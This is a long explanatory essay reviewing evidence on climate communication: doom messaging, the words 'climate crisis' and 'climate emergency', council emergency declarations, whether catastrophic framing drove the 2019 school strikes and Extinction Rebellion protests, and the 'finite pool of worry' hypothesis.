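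But the companies gain from fatalism only if fatalists would otherwise have campaigned, voted or bought differently. The companies could even lose if expecting collapse makes some people want to ban fossil fuels, as Bilén and colleagues suspect. So this premise adds no evidence of its own and only describes who would benefit if the other two were true.

The fact that doom messages benefit oil companies also doesn't show that the companies are responsible for them. Suzuki is a career environmentalist, and his fatalistic headline reached nearly a fifth of Canadians. People who share Mann's aims can spread doom sincerely. Telling them that they are helping oil companies may persuade them to stop, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about the climate.

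### What defenders of dire warnings reply

Defenders of dire warnings answer that many people who hear the worst become more determined. In an opinion piece on Common Dreams, one writer accepts that a few people will despair but predicts, without offering evidence for the proportion, that "far more" will "take this message and fight back". Some people do respond this way. Some of the climate marchers in the interviews described earlier had no hope and marched out of duty, and Hallam built his recruitment talk around the claim that dangerous warming was already locked in.

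The philosophical essay *Too Late to Panic?* offers one explanation. It examines writers it calls eco-miserabilists, who mourn what climate change has destroyed and reject the usual reassurances, and argues that their criticism still rests on a kind of hope, even a utopian one. Someone may have given up on saving the present way of life and still think a better one could follow. A survey that asks only whether it is "too late" would group them with people who have stopped caring.

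None of this contradicts Mayer and Smith. In the invented example, a fifth of the fatalists were active, so a campaigner could meet many of them. Their existence shows that fatalism doesn't always stop people from acting, but not that fatalism makes people act more.

Another reply is that a frightening warning may be accurate. In 2021 the journal *Nature* surveyed scientists who wrote the latest IPCC report, and YouGov later put some of the same questions to 1,000 Americans. The Americans were less anxious about climate change than the scientists and less likely to expect catastrophic effects in their lifetimes. Only 92 of the 233 scientists replied, and the most worried may have been the most likely to reply. But if the scientists are right, many Americans need a more alarming message than the one they have absorbed. By February 2026, nearly half of Americans expected to see catastrophic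 effects in their lifetimes, and majorities still wanted the country to do more (YouGov, 2026).

In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues argue that researchers have studied the most extreme outcomes too little. If scientists avoid the subject for fear of spreading doom, nobody will know how likely those outcomes are, and governments can't prepare for them. Their argument supports catastrophic messages but not doom messages, because it treats disaster as possible and in need of study, not as certain. Mann and his co-authors also wanted scientists to be frank about worst cases.

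The line is harder to draw in practice, because scientists themselves disagree about how much people can still change the future. *Climate futures* (Finnerty, Piazza and Levine, 2025) analysed how 27 environmentally concerned scientists from 11 countries talked about the future. They sometimes described collapse as the likely course of events and sometimes described the future as something people could still transform.

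### When the deadline passes

Campaigners often try to convey urgency without fatalism by setting a deadline. The most famous is "12 years left", which dates from the IPCC's 2018 report on limiting warming to 1.5°C. According to the report, staying within that limit with little or no overshoot would require cutting the world's net carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030. Journalists and activists shortened this to 12 years to save the planet, which sounds as if action after 2030 would be pointless.

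A deadline of this kind makes a gradual problem look as if it is won or lost at a single moment. Mann prefers to compare climate change to a minefield, where each step forward is more dangerous than the last and it always makes sense to stop. This is closer to the science than a cliff edge, which suggests that people are safe until they go over and lost afterwards.

*Navigating the climate change minefield* tested both comparisons on 1,542 Americans, who read a paragraph that described climate change as a cliff edge or a minefield and either did or didn't mention human agency. The researchers counted answers as doomist if people thought the problem was urgent but that society wouldn't solve it or that their own actions wouldn't matter. Both metaphors made a solution seem more feasible without making the problem seem less urgent, but only when the paragraph mentioned human agency. So the cliff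 edge didn't do the harm that its critics expected. But the cliff was still ahead of the readers, so the study didn't test the worry about deadlines, which is about what people will think once the date has passed.

Extinction Rebellion demanded that Britain reach net zero emissions by 2025, and Britain didn't. Guy McPherson predicted that humans would be extinct within ten years, which Mann and colleagues cited in 2017 as an example of doomism. Those ten years are nearly up, and humanity is not about to disappear. A failed prediction of extinction may make people trust the next warning less. A missed target may convince people who took the deadline literally that it really is too late, while others will dismiss it and wait for the next date.

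In the American surveys, the share of people who think it is too late was no higher in 2023 than before "12 years left" became a slogan, so the slogan doesn't seem to have created many fatalists while its deadline was still years away. But interest may have faded. Axios' *Internet response to dire UN climate report was muted vs. 2018* (2021) reports that the IPCC's 2021 report drew far less attention online than the 2018 one. Axios suggested that the shock was wearing off, or that the coverage was so alarming that people turned away. The figures can't show which explanation is right, or whether people were simply busy with other news.

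Communicators still use deadlines. Re.Climate's *What Do Canadians Really Think About Climate Change in 2025?* (2025) advises them to say that climate change is "a ticking clock" and that "later is too late". Yet Climate Access' *What do Canadians really think about climate change?* reports that growing segments of the Canadian public think it is "probably too late". To them, "later is too late" may sound like confirmation that the chance to act has passed. A campaigner could avoid this by tying the date to a specific target and saying what can still be saved if the world misses it. For example, halving emissions by 2030 would give a good chance of holding warming near 1.5°C, and halving them by 2035 would still prevent a great deal of damage.

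## Do the words "climate emergency" and "climate crisis" change anything?

The phrases "climate crisis" and "climate emergency" convey urgency without setting a date that can pass. Activists began asking journalists and governments to use them because they thought "climate change" sounded too mild. Thunberg, for instance, asked people in a tweet to stop saying "climate change" and say climate crisis, emergency or breakdown instead. If she was right that the words matter, swapping one term for another would be the easiest way to make a message more alarming.

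### How the terms spread

"Climate crisis" caught on before "climate emergency". *Transformative Frames for Climate Threat in the Anthropocene* dates one spike in talk of a crisis to 2006, when Al Gore released the film *An Inconvenient Truth*, and another to the years after 2017.

"Climate emergency" spread largely through local government. Darebin, a council in Melbourne, became the first to declare a climate emergency on 5 December 2016, according to the news site Smart Cities Dive. The House of Commons declared one on 1 May 2019. Constance became the first German municipality to do so the next day, and almost 70 others followed by October, according to the research institute IÖW. Harvey-Scholes (2019) counted 249 British declarations by September in *Climate Emergency Declarations Accelerating Decarbonisation?* Bailey later counted more than 1,948 local authorities in 34 countries that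 had declared one.

In May 2019 the *Guardian* changed its style guide to prefer "climate crisis" and "climate emergency" to "climate change", and "global heating" to "global warming". Its editor, Katharine Viner, said that "climate change" sounded "rather passive and gentle" for what scientists were describing. Other outlets, including the American network Telemundo, the Spanish news agency EFE and the *Hindustan Times*, made similar changes. Oxford Dictionaries chose "climate emergency" as its 2019 word of the year, according to a Washington Examiner *Word of the Week* column that is sceptical that new words bring new beliefs. "Climate crisis" entered the Oxford English Dictionary in 2021.

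The best count of newspaper use is in *From “Climate Change” to “Climate Crisis”?*, for which Schäfer, Hase and colleagues searched 89,887 articles on climate change from 16 newspapers in eight countries. Before 2019, about 2.5% of the articles contained at least one urgent label, such as "climate crisis" or "climate catastrophe". The share rose to 12.5% in 2019 and 17.1% in 2021. Nearly 99% of the 2021 articles still contained "climate change", so journalists mostly used the new terms alongside the old one.

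That last figure is partly an artefact of the search, which collected only articles that used "climate change", "global warming" or "greenhouse effect" at least twice and so missed any that referred only to a crisis. The *Guardian* also supplied 14% of the articles, more than any other paper, and its own rule must explain some of the rise, but not all of it, because American and Thai newspapers also used urgent labels more often than the overall average.

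The counts also don't separate journalists' own choice of words from reports of what others had declared. New Zealand's papers used "climate emergency" in 2.2% of their articles, compared with 0.6% in Britain, and Schäfer and colleagues suggest that local councils' declarations may be the reason. A Mount Royal University article on Toronto's daily papers found 667 articles with the phrase between 2018 and April 2021, when governments were declaring emergencies.

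These counts end in 2021, and some institutions have since moved the other way. In July 2025 Durham County Council, in northern England, rescinded its declaration after Reform UK, a party that opposes net zero targets, won control. One council's reversal doesn't establish a general retreat. Some researchers who study the terms also now advise against them. *If You Want Americans to Pay Attention to Climate Change* (2024), an article by two psychologists in The Conversation, says communicators should avoid "overheated language".

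### What happens when only the term changes

Feldman and Hart (2021), in *Upping the ante?*, ran one of the first experiments on the new terms. They showed 2,333 people mock Associated Press tweets, each with a headline, a picture and the opening of a story. The tweets used "climate change", "climate crisis" or "climate emergency" and covered the impacts of climate change, action against it, or both.

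Which of the three terms readers saw made no detectable difference to their fear, hope, collective efficacy, support for climate policy or intentions to take political action. If equal numbers of readers saw each term, the experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 standard deviations, half the average for fear appeals, and a higher chance of detecting a larger one. Readers did find news that used "climate emergency" slightly less credible and less newsworthy than news that used "climate change".

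The subject of the tweets mattered more than the terms they used. Tweets about impacts made people more afraid and lowered their sense of efficacy, while tweets about action tended to make them hopeful. The New Statesman (2021) presented the study as support for a warning it quoted, that "crisis-only framing" leaves people feeling powerless. The study supports that warning only if the phrase means coverage that dwells on damage, because the word "crisis" had no effect on efficacy.

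In *Should We Change the Term We Use for “Climate Change”?*, Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and Sinatra (2024) tested the terms in survey questions instead of news. They randomly assigned each of 5,137 Americans to one of five terms and asked how familiar, concerning and urgent they found it. They also asked about support for climate policies and willingness to eat less red meat.

About 70% said they were concerned about "climate change" or "global warming", 65% about a "climate crisis" or "climate emergency", and 48% about "climate justice". "Crisis" and "emergency" seemed no more urgent than the older terms. With about 1,000 people per term, the 5-point gap between the older terms and "crisis" or "emergency" is probably not due to chance, but it is small compared with the gap between the parties. When the term was "climate change", 91% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned.

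The researchers think familiarity explains the pattern. Close to 90% of people knew "climate change" and "global warming", and only 33% knew "climate justice". But the answers may also reflect what people think of the label rather than how much they worry. Someone who worries a good deal about the climate but thinks "emergency" is the wrong word might say that she isn't concerned about the "climate emergency".

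USC Price School's announcement of the result, *Just say "climate change"*, says that "the gentler approach is more effective". That was true for concern, but support for policies and willingness to eat less meat were roughly the same whichever term people saw.

*Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action* (Goldwert, Van Bavel and Vlasceanu, 2024) reports the widest test across countries. Its 6,132 participants read a definition and answered questions that used one of ten terms, including "global boiling" and "carbon pollution". In the first experiment, with about 4,500 people from 63 countries, 74% were willing to take climate action. In the second, an American replication with 1,601 people, 57% were. Willingness did not depend on the term in either experiment. A Bayesian analysis, which can support a null result because it compares how well "no difference"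 and "some difference" predict the data, strongly favoured no difference.

| Experiment | Participants | Where they saw the term | Effect of "crisis" or "emergency" compared with "climate change" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hung and Bayrak | 1,892 in Taiwan | Telephone survey questions | None on any of 13 questions ("crisis" only) |
| Feldman and Hart | 2,333 | Mock news tweets | None on engagement; "emergency" slightly less credible |
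| Bruine de Bruin and colleagues | 5,137 in the US | Survey questions | Concern about 5 points lower, urgency no higher |
| Goldwert and colleagues, first experiment | About 4,500 in 63 countries | A definition and survey questions | None on willingness to act |
| Goldwert and colleagues, second experiment | 1,601 in the US | A definition and survey questions | None on willingness to act, policy support or concern |

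In the Taiwanese survey *Comparing the effects of climate change labelling* (Hung and Bayrak, 2020), people asked about the "climate crisis" answered, on average, almost exactly like those asked about "climate change" (4.07 against 4.05 for worry). In some subgroups, the word "crisis" made a difference. Women were slightly more inclined to act, men said they talked about the subject less often, and people who favour social hierarchy had less faith in collective action. The survey is sometimes cited as evidence that the stronger term backfires, despite the similar averages.

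These differences may well be due to chance. Hung and Bayrak compared answers to 13 questions in ten subgroups, which makes 130 comparisons. They found eight significant differences, and chance alone would produce six or seven. Two of the eight come from a subgroup of fewer than 60 people with individualist values. An older pilot study found that "climate crisis" worried American college students less than any other term it tested, but Feldman and Hart did not find this in a much larger sample.

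### Why one word may do so little

Most people already have a view of climate change and learn nothing from a new name for it. Bruine de Bruin told the news site Grist that many people are already concerned, so the choice of word probably won't motivate them. In the 63 countries, three-quarters of participants were willing to act whatever the term, which left limited room for any word to raise the figure.

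Feldman suggested to Grist in 2021 that the tweets may also have been too short for the term to register. She also thought that people might no longer notice it, since by one count "climate crisis" was 20 times more common that year than in 2018, and "climate emergency" 76 times. Her second suggestion is hard to reconcile with Bruine de Bruin's explanation, because Americans in a study published three years later still found the new terms less familiar than the old ones. Perhaps people who follow the news closely had tired of the terms while many others had barely heard them.

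A more serious problem is that no experiment can undo participants' past exposure to the terms. Suppose years of headlines about a crisis had raised average worry from 50 to 55 on a 100-point scale. People who then read a tweet that says "crisis" would score 55, and so would people who read one that says "change". The experiment would show no effect, even though the headlines had raised worry by 5 points, because it measures only the effect of one more use of the word. Feldman and Hart acknowledge that longer exposure might build support or cause disengagement, according to Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021).

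That cumulative effect is hard to measure in any other way. The terms spread in 2019, the same year as the school strikes, the Extinction Rebellion protests and heavy news coverage of both, so a later rise in worry could have come from any of them.

### Do the words work on institutions instead?

Feldman doesn't think her results mean that people should drop the terms. She says the new vocabulary reflects a wider shift, in which journalists, politicians and scientists treat the climate as needing immediate attention. The words could also help that shift along if an editor who has adopted "climate emergency" finds it harder to leave the subject off the front page.

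Viner also said the *Guardian* changed its terms to be "scientifically precise", a reason that experiments on readers can't test. Others dispute that the terms are precise. The German climate journalist Nick Reimer argues that a crisis is by definition short, which climate change is not. Matthew Nisbet, a communication scholar, and Andrew Revkin, an environmental writer, object that "climate emergency journalism" reports worst cases without saying how likely they are.

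A council's declaration is easier to assess than a newspaper's vocabulary, because one can look at what the council did next. Hoboken, New Jersey, drew up a climate action plan and an emissions inventory within two years of its declaration, and Smart Cities Dive credits the declaration with pushing the city to do so. Canada declared a climate emergency in June 2019 and approved an oil pipeline expansion the next day. *Mapping the movement for climate change and health in England*, which gives the Canadian example, calls a declaration merely symbolic unless concrete action follows, and notes that the vast majority leave out specific policies so that politicians of different parties can vote for them. That gives campaigners little to hold a council to afterwards.

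*Beyond the words*, a page on the campaign website Climate Emergency Declaration, reports a study that found more ambitious and inclusive planning by councils that had declared a climate emergency, and calls it a vindication for campaigners. But plans are only a first step, and the same page lists whether emissions are dropping among the unanswered questions.

Councils that are keener on climate action are also more likely to declare an emergency. A council with a strong green party and an energetic climate officer would probably have written an ambitious plan anyway. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 councils that declared an emergency adopted a new climate policy in the next three years, compared with 30 of 100 that didn't declare one. If 45 of the first group and 25 of the second had adopted one in the three years before, the first group was already 20 ahead, and the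 declarations could explain at most 10 of the 30-council gap. Even those 10 may be due to something else, such as an election that brought in councillors who wanted both the declaration and the policy.

Even that correction is impossible in much of the research, because it covers only places that declared. Harvey-Scholes reviewed declarations, and IÖW sent a questionnaire to German municipalities that had made them, asking who had been involved and what the declarations contained. For *What next for local government climate emergency declarations?*, Howarth, Lane and Fankhauser (2021) interviewed experts and practitioners who had helped to spread declarations in London, and identified four routes by which councils came to declare. Interviews like these can show how a declaration came about and what officials think it did for them, but not what the same council would have done without one.

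Comparing councils with close votes would be fairer. A council that passed its motion by one vote is probably much like one that rejected it by one vote, so a later difference in their policies would be better evidence that the declaration mattered. Councils that rescind a declaration could also provide evidence, although a new party in power usually changes much else too.

In *Crisis as catalyst?*, Hölscher, Smeds and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should look for diffuse effects of climate emergency declarations on how city governments work, rather than for policies that follow directly from them. A declaration might, for example, lead a transport department to consult the climate officer for the first time, which would not appear in a list of new policies. But the more loosely researchers define an effect, the harder it becomes to find a council where the declaration had none.

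Declarations may also affect a council's ambitions more than its ability to act. Bailey argues that local governments need more money, more powers and supportive national policy to reach their targets, but a declaration provides none of these.

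## Did catastrophic framing cause the 2019 climate protests?

The wave of emergency declarations in 2019 coincided with the largest climate protests the world had seen. These protests are the best evidence that defenders of frightening messages have, because millions of people took to the streets, which none of the megastudies measured. Greta Thunberg had told the powerful to panic and Extinction Rebellion had put extinction in its name, but people may have protested for reasons unrelated to catastrophic framing, which presents climate change mainly as a catastrophe.

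### What happened, and how many came

Thunberg, then 15, skipped school on 20 August 2018 to protest alone outside the Swedish parliament, and continued until the election on 9 September. In October the IPCC published its report on 1.5°C of warming. On 31 October Extinction Rebellion read out its declaration in London and blocked a road, and police arrested 15 people. Global school strikes followed in March, May, September and November 2019.

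Nobody has a reliable count of the strikers. *New kids on the block*, by de Moor, De Vydt and colleagues (2020), estimates 1 million for March and 6 million for September. *Protest for a future*, a survey report by much the same team (Wahlström, Kocyba and colleagues), gives more than 1.6 million for March. The 7.6 million often quoted for September comes from the organisers' website, Global Climate Strike. *Extinction Rebellion*, by Carvalho and Gardner, gives the fullest account of that group's turnout.

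| Date | Event | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2018 | Thunberg's first strike | 1 |
| 31 October 2018 | Extinction Rebellion's launch | About 1,000 (Carvalho and Gardner) or 1,500 (the group's Los Angeles branch) |
| 15 March 2019 | First global strike | 1 million or 1.6 million (researchers' two figures) |
| April 2019 | Extinction Rebellion occupies parts of central London for two weeks | Thousands |
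| 20 September 2019 | First day of the third global strike | Over 4 million (Thunberg's figure) |
| 20–27 September 2019 | Whole week of the third global strike | 6 million (researchers) or 7.6 million (organisers) |

### Who credits the frame

Undark (2019), an American science magazine, claimed that Thunberg "has started an international protest movement" by framing climate change "in terms of personal and immediate fear". Waging Nonviolence (2019) called Extinction Rebellion a "nonviolent weaponization of climate desperation". Before Extinction Rebellion existed, Roger Hallam wrote a strategy paper in December 2017 describing how fear might lead people to act. According to an account that Carvalho and Gardner quote, the paper accepted that the truth might make most people switch off but predicted that it would frighten 1% to 5% enough to act.

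Another admirer of the protests, the British environmentalist Jonathon Porritt, wrote that Extinction Rebellion had achieved in 11 days of April what had eluded campaigners for 20 years, and he gave part of the credit to its "inclusive, creative, respectful" tone. Grist contrasted the "alarmist language" of David Wallace-Wells with the young strikers' "effective messaging". Undark also preferred Thunberg to Wallace-Wells, but thought her fear made her effective. Since the two publications cite Thunberg in support of opposite advice, her success alone is weak evidence about the effect of fear.

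Thunberg also told audiences that "there is still time to change everything around". So the strikes are at most evidence that catastrophic messages can mobilize people when they leave a way out. Hallam's early talk was closer to a doom message, and it recruited for a much smaller campaign.

### What the claim has to explain

If frightening messages caused the 2019 protests, we need to know why earlier ones hadn't had the same effect. In The Ecologist's *The rise of a new climate activism*, Alice Bell, then writing a history of climate change, recalls a similar moment in 2006, when the BBC ran a "climate chaos" series. Al Gore's film came out the same year. By 2009 activists were presenting the UN summit in Copenhagen as a now-or-never chance, and up to 100,000 people demonstrated there. Alarm accompanied that wave of protest too, but the wave was far smaller than in 2019 and shrank when the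 summit failed.

In 2017 Wallace-Wells's "The Uninhabitable Earth" reached more than two million readers. Sierra Club's *Fear Factor* expressed hope that fear would be the "propellant" for "immediate, dramatic action", but no protests on the scale of 2019 followed within the year. The journalist David Roberts, quoted by Common Dreams (2017), suggested that society might need "some fear and paralysis before a collective breakthrough". The effect may take time, but if fear can work after a delay of any length, every protest will follow some frightening article, and no evidence could count against the theory.

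A better reply is that campaigners had been avoiding fear. An Australian activist who later co-founded the local Extinction Rebellion told Carvalho and Gardner that during Barack Obama's presidency environmental groups kept saying that "fear doesn't work" and talked about renewables and jobs instead. On this account, the public had read alarming journalism for years, but 2018 was the first time in a while that it heard the alarm from people who also offered something to join. That is plausible, but it would mean that alarm and organisation together caused the protests, not alarm alone.

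De Moor and colleagues found much continuity between the new campaigns and older ones. Extinction Rebellion and Fridays for Future, the school strikers' movement, both warned of apocalypse. But the researchers thought the main change was that the new groups put their demands to governments and presented themselves as "beyond politics", while earlier climate justice campaigners had named clear enemies. People of many political views can support a demand like "Listen to the science".

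Extinction Rebellion's history also gives reason to doubt the claim. In early 2018 its founders toured Britain with the most frightening version of their talk and, according to Carvalho and Gardner, attracted little more than "a few anarchists, vegan activists or anti-capitalists". In mid-October the columnist George Monbiot mentioned the campaign in the *Guardian*, the American senator Bernie Sanders shared the article, and about a thousand people came to the launch. Far more people had heard the message by then, though it was no more frightening than before. But the IPCC report came out that same month, so some of the new recruits may also have been more willing to listen.

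The school strikes also grew while their message stayed much the same. The research teams estimated turnout in seven cities in both March and September 2019.

| City | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 15,000–25,000 | 100,000–270,000 |
| Stockholm | 3,000–5,000 | 40,000–50,000 |
| Florence | 10,000–30,000 | 50,000 |
| Vienna | 15,000–25,000 | 30,000 |
| Warsaw | 6,700 | 12,000 |
| Malmö | 600–650 | 1,500 |
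| Brussels | 30,000–35,000 | 15,000 |

A constant message can't explain why turnout rose about tenfold in Stockholm and fell by half in Brussels. The organisers did change whom they invited. In September they explicitly called on adults to join, and the median age of the people surveyed rose from 21 to 28.

### What the strikers told researchers

Wahlström and colleagues surveyed strikers in 13 European cities in March. De Moor, Uba and colleagues repeated the survey in 19 cities in September, including New York, Mexico City and Sydney (*Protest for a future II*). Interviewers tend to approach people who look friendly, so a colleague chose whom they approached, for example by counting rows in a march and pointing to one person in every tenth row. The people chosen got a flyer with a link to an online questionnaire.

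In March, 1,905 people answered the questionnaire, about 19% of those who got a flyer, with rates from 12% in Amsterdam to 30% in Stockholm. In September, 3,154 people answered, about 24%, with rates from 8% in Mexico City to 34% in Helsinki. Teenagers seem to have answered less often than adults. In Stockholm in March, 76% of the people researchers interviewed on the spot were under 20, compared with 54% of those who filled in the questionnaire. The researchers also left out children under 14 in March, and in most countries those under 15 in September.

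Strikers in both months said climate change made them feel more worried and angry than hopeless. In September, hopelessness was the least common of the seven emotions listed, though 36% of people aged 25 or under and 34% of older people felt it "quite" or "very much". De Moor and colleagues found its low ranking unsurprising because "hope is a prerequisite for action". But about a third of the people surveyed felt hopeless and had come anyway, which suggests that hope is not a prerequisite.

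Still, 61% of the younger group and 55% of the older one agreed that they did not lose hope "even if things look bleak". The younger group was also more hopeful that policies could address climate change (54%, compared with 38% of the older group). In the seven cities surveyed twice, hope about policy generally fell a little between March and September, while turnout rose in six of them. In March, about half of all the protesters surveyed were at best lukewarm about whether the demonstration would make politicians keep their promises.

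These answers fit the idea that fear brought people out, but they can't confirm it, because the researchers surveyed only people who protested. In an invented example, 100 of a school's 1,000 pupils go on strike, and 90 of the strikers are frightened. If 540 of the 900 who stay in class are frightened too, then 14% of the frightened pupils strike and only 3% of the others do, so fear may well matter. If 810 of the 900 are frightened, 10% of both groups strike, and fear makes no difference. A survey of the strikers alone would find 90% of them frightened in both cases. The German strike experiment did include people who stayed away, but it tested what they expected of the turnout, not how they reacted to frightening messages.

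### Rival explanations

The surveys contain much more evidence about how people were recruited. In March, about 87% of school students came with friends, and fewer than 3% came alone. A third said someone had personally asked them to come, usually a friend or schoolmate, and 72% had asked somebody else. Schools make this kind of recruitment easy because they put hundreds of young people in one building every day. In Stockholm, one class after another announced in the days before the strike that it would walk there, and an event planned as a rally began with a march.

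Friendship networks can't fully explain the protests, since pupils also had friends in 2017, before the school strikes began. Two-thirds of the people who recruited others said that nobody had asked them to join, so something else must have prompted them. It may have been fear or the news that others were striking.

Existing organisations also helped. In Australia, pupils around the town of Castlemaine began striking in October 2018, with 20 to 50 people at each event. The Australian Youth Climate Coalition, which had more than 150,000 members and had campaigned for over ten years, then worked with them on a website and a strategy and ran workshops on organising. In September 2019, between 50,000 and 60,000 people marched in Sydney.

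The school strike itself was easy to copy, since a pupil needed only to make a placard and skip school on a Friday. Fisher and Nasrin (2020), in *Climate activism and its effects*, identify it as one of the most common tactics to gain momentum in recent years. Extinction Rebellion was also easy to join, because anyone who accepted its principles could act in its name. But students around the world had also gone on strike on the first day of the 2015 Paris climate summit, and no wave of protests followed. Thunberg's strike may have spread because it could be repeated every week, while the 2015 strike was tied to a single summit.

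Thunberg's example is another possible cause. When asked in March how much she had affected their decision to join, 45% of school students answered "quite" or "very much". In September the figure for young people was around 40%, and it had fallen since March in every country with comparable data except Sweden. The researchers didn't ask what about her had affected them. Teenagers might have been moved by her fear, or by seeing someone their own age refuse to go to school.

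In *The Greta Thunberg Effect*, Sabherwal, Ballew and colleagues (2021) looked for Thunberg's influence on the wider public in a survey of 1,303 American adults from November 2019. After adjustment for age and politics, people who were "extremely" familiar with her scored about 0.6 points higher on a five-point scale of intentions to take collective action than people who had never heard of her. Collective efficacy accounted for nearly half of this link, which fits the research on protest. The gap shrank to 0.4 points when the researchers also adjusted for support for climate activists in general. The link did not vary with age, but it was stronger among liberals.

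People who already meant to campaign probably followed the news about Thunberg more closely, so the survey can't show that she changed anyone's intentions. The researchers concede in The Conversation that they can't be sure the effect came from her rather than from climate activism more generally. The survey also measured familiarity with a person, not reactions to a frightening message. If anything, the role of collective efficacy suggests that people took from her the idea that ordinary people can win.

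The weather may have helped too. Wallace-Wells opens "Time to Panic" with the 2018 heatwave, which killed dozens of people "from Quebec to Japan", and with wildfires that burned more than a million acres of California. He presents them as signs that an age of panic has begun, but doesn't test whether they caused protests. The heatwave struck the northern hemisphere, and Australian pupils were among the early strikers. Local heat therefore can't explain all the protests, though news of the heatwave spread abroad.

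Political events gave protesters targets, but they explain the dates of the strikes better than their size. Thunberg timed her first strike to the Swedish election, and campaigners timed the September strikes to a UN climate summit in New York. Waging Nonviolence (2023) adds the European elections of May 2019, and the 2015 Paris Agreement had given activists a promise to hold governments to. But there is a UN summit almost every year, and the 2014 European elections brought no wave of school strikes.

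Media coverage clearly spread the protests, but it was also a result of them. An article in The Conversation notes that Extinction Rebellion's April actions, with more than 900 arrests, drew attention away even from Brexit. The news media mattered less to the youngest strikers. Fewer than 11% of school students at the March strike had learned of it mainly from newspapers, advertisements, radio or television, compared with 34% from social media and 55% from people they knew.

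### Moving a few people a long way

A frightening message could have little effect on the average person and still produce large protests, because protests need only a small share of the public. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that one adult in ten is already alarmed about the climate. After a mild message 2% of them protest, after a frightening one 12% do, and nobody else responds to either. Average worry and policy support would barely change, but turnout would rise sixfold, from 0.2% of all adults to 1.2%. Germany's September strikes were about that size. Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service, reports a turnout of over a million, based on estimates "from organizers and others".

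There is some evidence that the protesters were already concerned. Researchers who surveyed Extinction Rebellion's protests told The Political Quarterly that participants were very well informed and that the vast majority had protested before. *Heading for Extinction* cites an analysis in which many British members were new to climate protest and civil disobedience. These findings could both be true if many members had protested before for other causes, such as peace, but had never risked arrest for the climate. The talk may have moved such people by making inaction feel shameful. Hallam asked his listeners whether they could look their grandchildren in the eye, which appeals to duty at least as much as to fear.

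Messages aimed at a minority can make a group unpopular with the wider public. Gathercole Lam (2021), a member of Extinction Rebellion's media team, writes in *This is about change, not popularity* that the group was named the top influence on climate and, a few months later, the most disliked disruptive protest group. She accepts this as normal for movements that bring about change. Her view is reasonable for a group that needs 1,000 volunteers willing to go to prison, but less so for one that needs a majority in parliament.

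### What would settle it

To separate the effect of the catastrophic frame from the effect of organisation, researchers would have to vary one while holding the other fixed. They could choose 80 schools where a strike is planned and give half of them a leaflet about catastrophe. The other half would get a leaflet with the same date and demand that describes what the policy would achieve. At half the schools in each group, organisers would also ask every volunteer to bring three friends. The researchers would then count who turned up.

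| | Catastrophe leaflet | Policy leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| **Volunteers bring friends** | 20 schools | 20 schools |
| **Leaflet only** | 20 schools | 20 schools |

If only the rows differed, the cause would be organisation, and if only the columns differed, it would be the frame. The frightening leaflet might also work only when a friend does the inviting, which would explain why Hallam's talk achieved so little before people had heard of the campaign. The researchers would have to assign whole schools to conditions, because pupils in the same school would show one another their leaflets.

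A cheaper study would survey whole classes a month before a strike, ask pupils what messages they had seen and how frightened they were, and then record who joined the strike. It could not rule out that pupils already keener on the cause seek out more alarming news, but it would at least include pupils who did not strike.

### The fall after 2019

The large street protests ended in early 2020, when governments banned gatherings to slow the spread of Covid, so their end isn't evidence that people had tired of catastrophic warnings or that the strikes would have faded anyway.

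The protests' failure to recover is more informative. In 2023 Waging Nonviolence still described 2019 as the movement's latest peak, although 93% of EU citizens called climate change a serious problem. So widespread concern is not enough to produce mass protest. Catastrophic language apparently isn't enough either, since campaigners and newspapers were still using it after the crowds had gone.

The language may still have helped start the wave, because a message can bring people out once and then lose its effect. Protesters may have concluded, as many did after Copenhagen, that they had been told it was now or never and governments had not acted. The drop in hope between March and September 2019 is weak evidence of this, but turnout was still rising then. Other causes are just as plausible. Pupils left school and lost the network that had brought them out, and Carnegie Endowment for International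 Peace (2024) reports a growing backlash against climate activism. Earlier waves also rose and fell within a few years, whatever their slogans.

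## Does worry about one danger crowd out worry about others?

The finite pool of worry is the hypothesis that people have a limited capacity for worry, so concern about one danger displaces concern about another. If this is right, public concern about climate change should have fallen in 2020, when the pandemic stopped the climate strikers' marches and gave people something new to worry about. Climate campaigners who see AI taking over the headlines may fear the same effect. Critics of warnings about AI and extinction similarly argue that these warnings distract people from the harm AI already does.

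### Where the idea comes from

In 1991 the psychologists Linville and Fischer asked people whether they would rather have two emotionally weighty events happen together or apart. People generally preferred to spread them out. The researchers proposed that coping uses up emotional resources that take time to recover. Their experiments were about the timing of events and did not test whether worrying about politics leaves less worry for the climate.

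Weber (2006), a psychologist at Columbia University, argued that global warming doesn't frighten people because it seems abstract and distant. She warned that making its consequences more vivid could lead people to worry more about global warming but less about other risks.

Her main evidence was an experiment she and two colleagues had run with 14 Argentine farmers. The farmers planned a season's crops for an imaginary farm, then planned them again after reading a forecast of a very dry spring. Each time, they rated four worries from 0 to 10.

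| Worry | Without the forecast | With the forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 8.6 | 8.1 | −0.5 |
| Weather and climate | 7.5 | 8.4 | +0.9 |
| Cost of seed, fertilizer and other supplies | 4.7 | 6.5 | +1.8 |
| Crop prices | 8.1 | 8.3 | +0.2 |
| Total | 28.9 | 31.3 | +2.4 |

Weber stresses the first two rows. The farmers worried less about politics once they worried more about the weather, although the political situation was the same in both scenarios. But they also worried much more about the cost of supplies, and their total worry went up, which is not what one would expect of a pool with a fixed size. (The pool may not have been full to begin with, but then worry about politics had no need to fall.)

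The evidence that political worry fell is also weak. The drop was half a point among 14 people and was significant only by a looser standard than usual. Every farmer did the task without the forecast first, so political worry might have fallen the second time regardless of the forecast. Farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, with correlations of −0.50 and −0.47, but in a group of 14 a correlation has to reach about 0.53 to be significant by the usual standard.

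### Worry, attention and priority

Much of the disagreement about the hypothesis comes from treating worry, attention and priority as the same thing. Worry is how much a danger troubles someone. Attention is the time and space people give it, for example by reading or posting about it. Priority is its rank when people or governments can't deal with everything at once.

Attention and priority are necessarily limited, because a person can't read about two dangers at the same time and only one danger can rank first. Worry isn't limited in this way, since a person can rate their worry about every danger as 10 out of 10.

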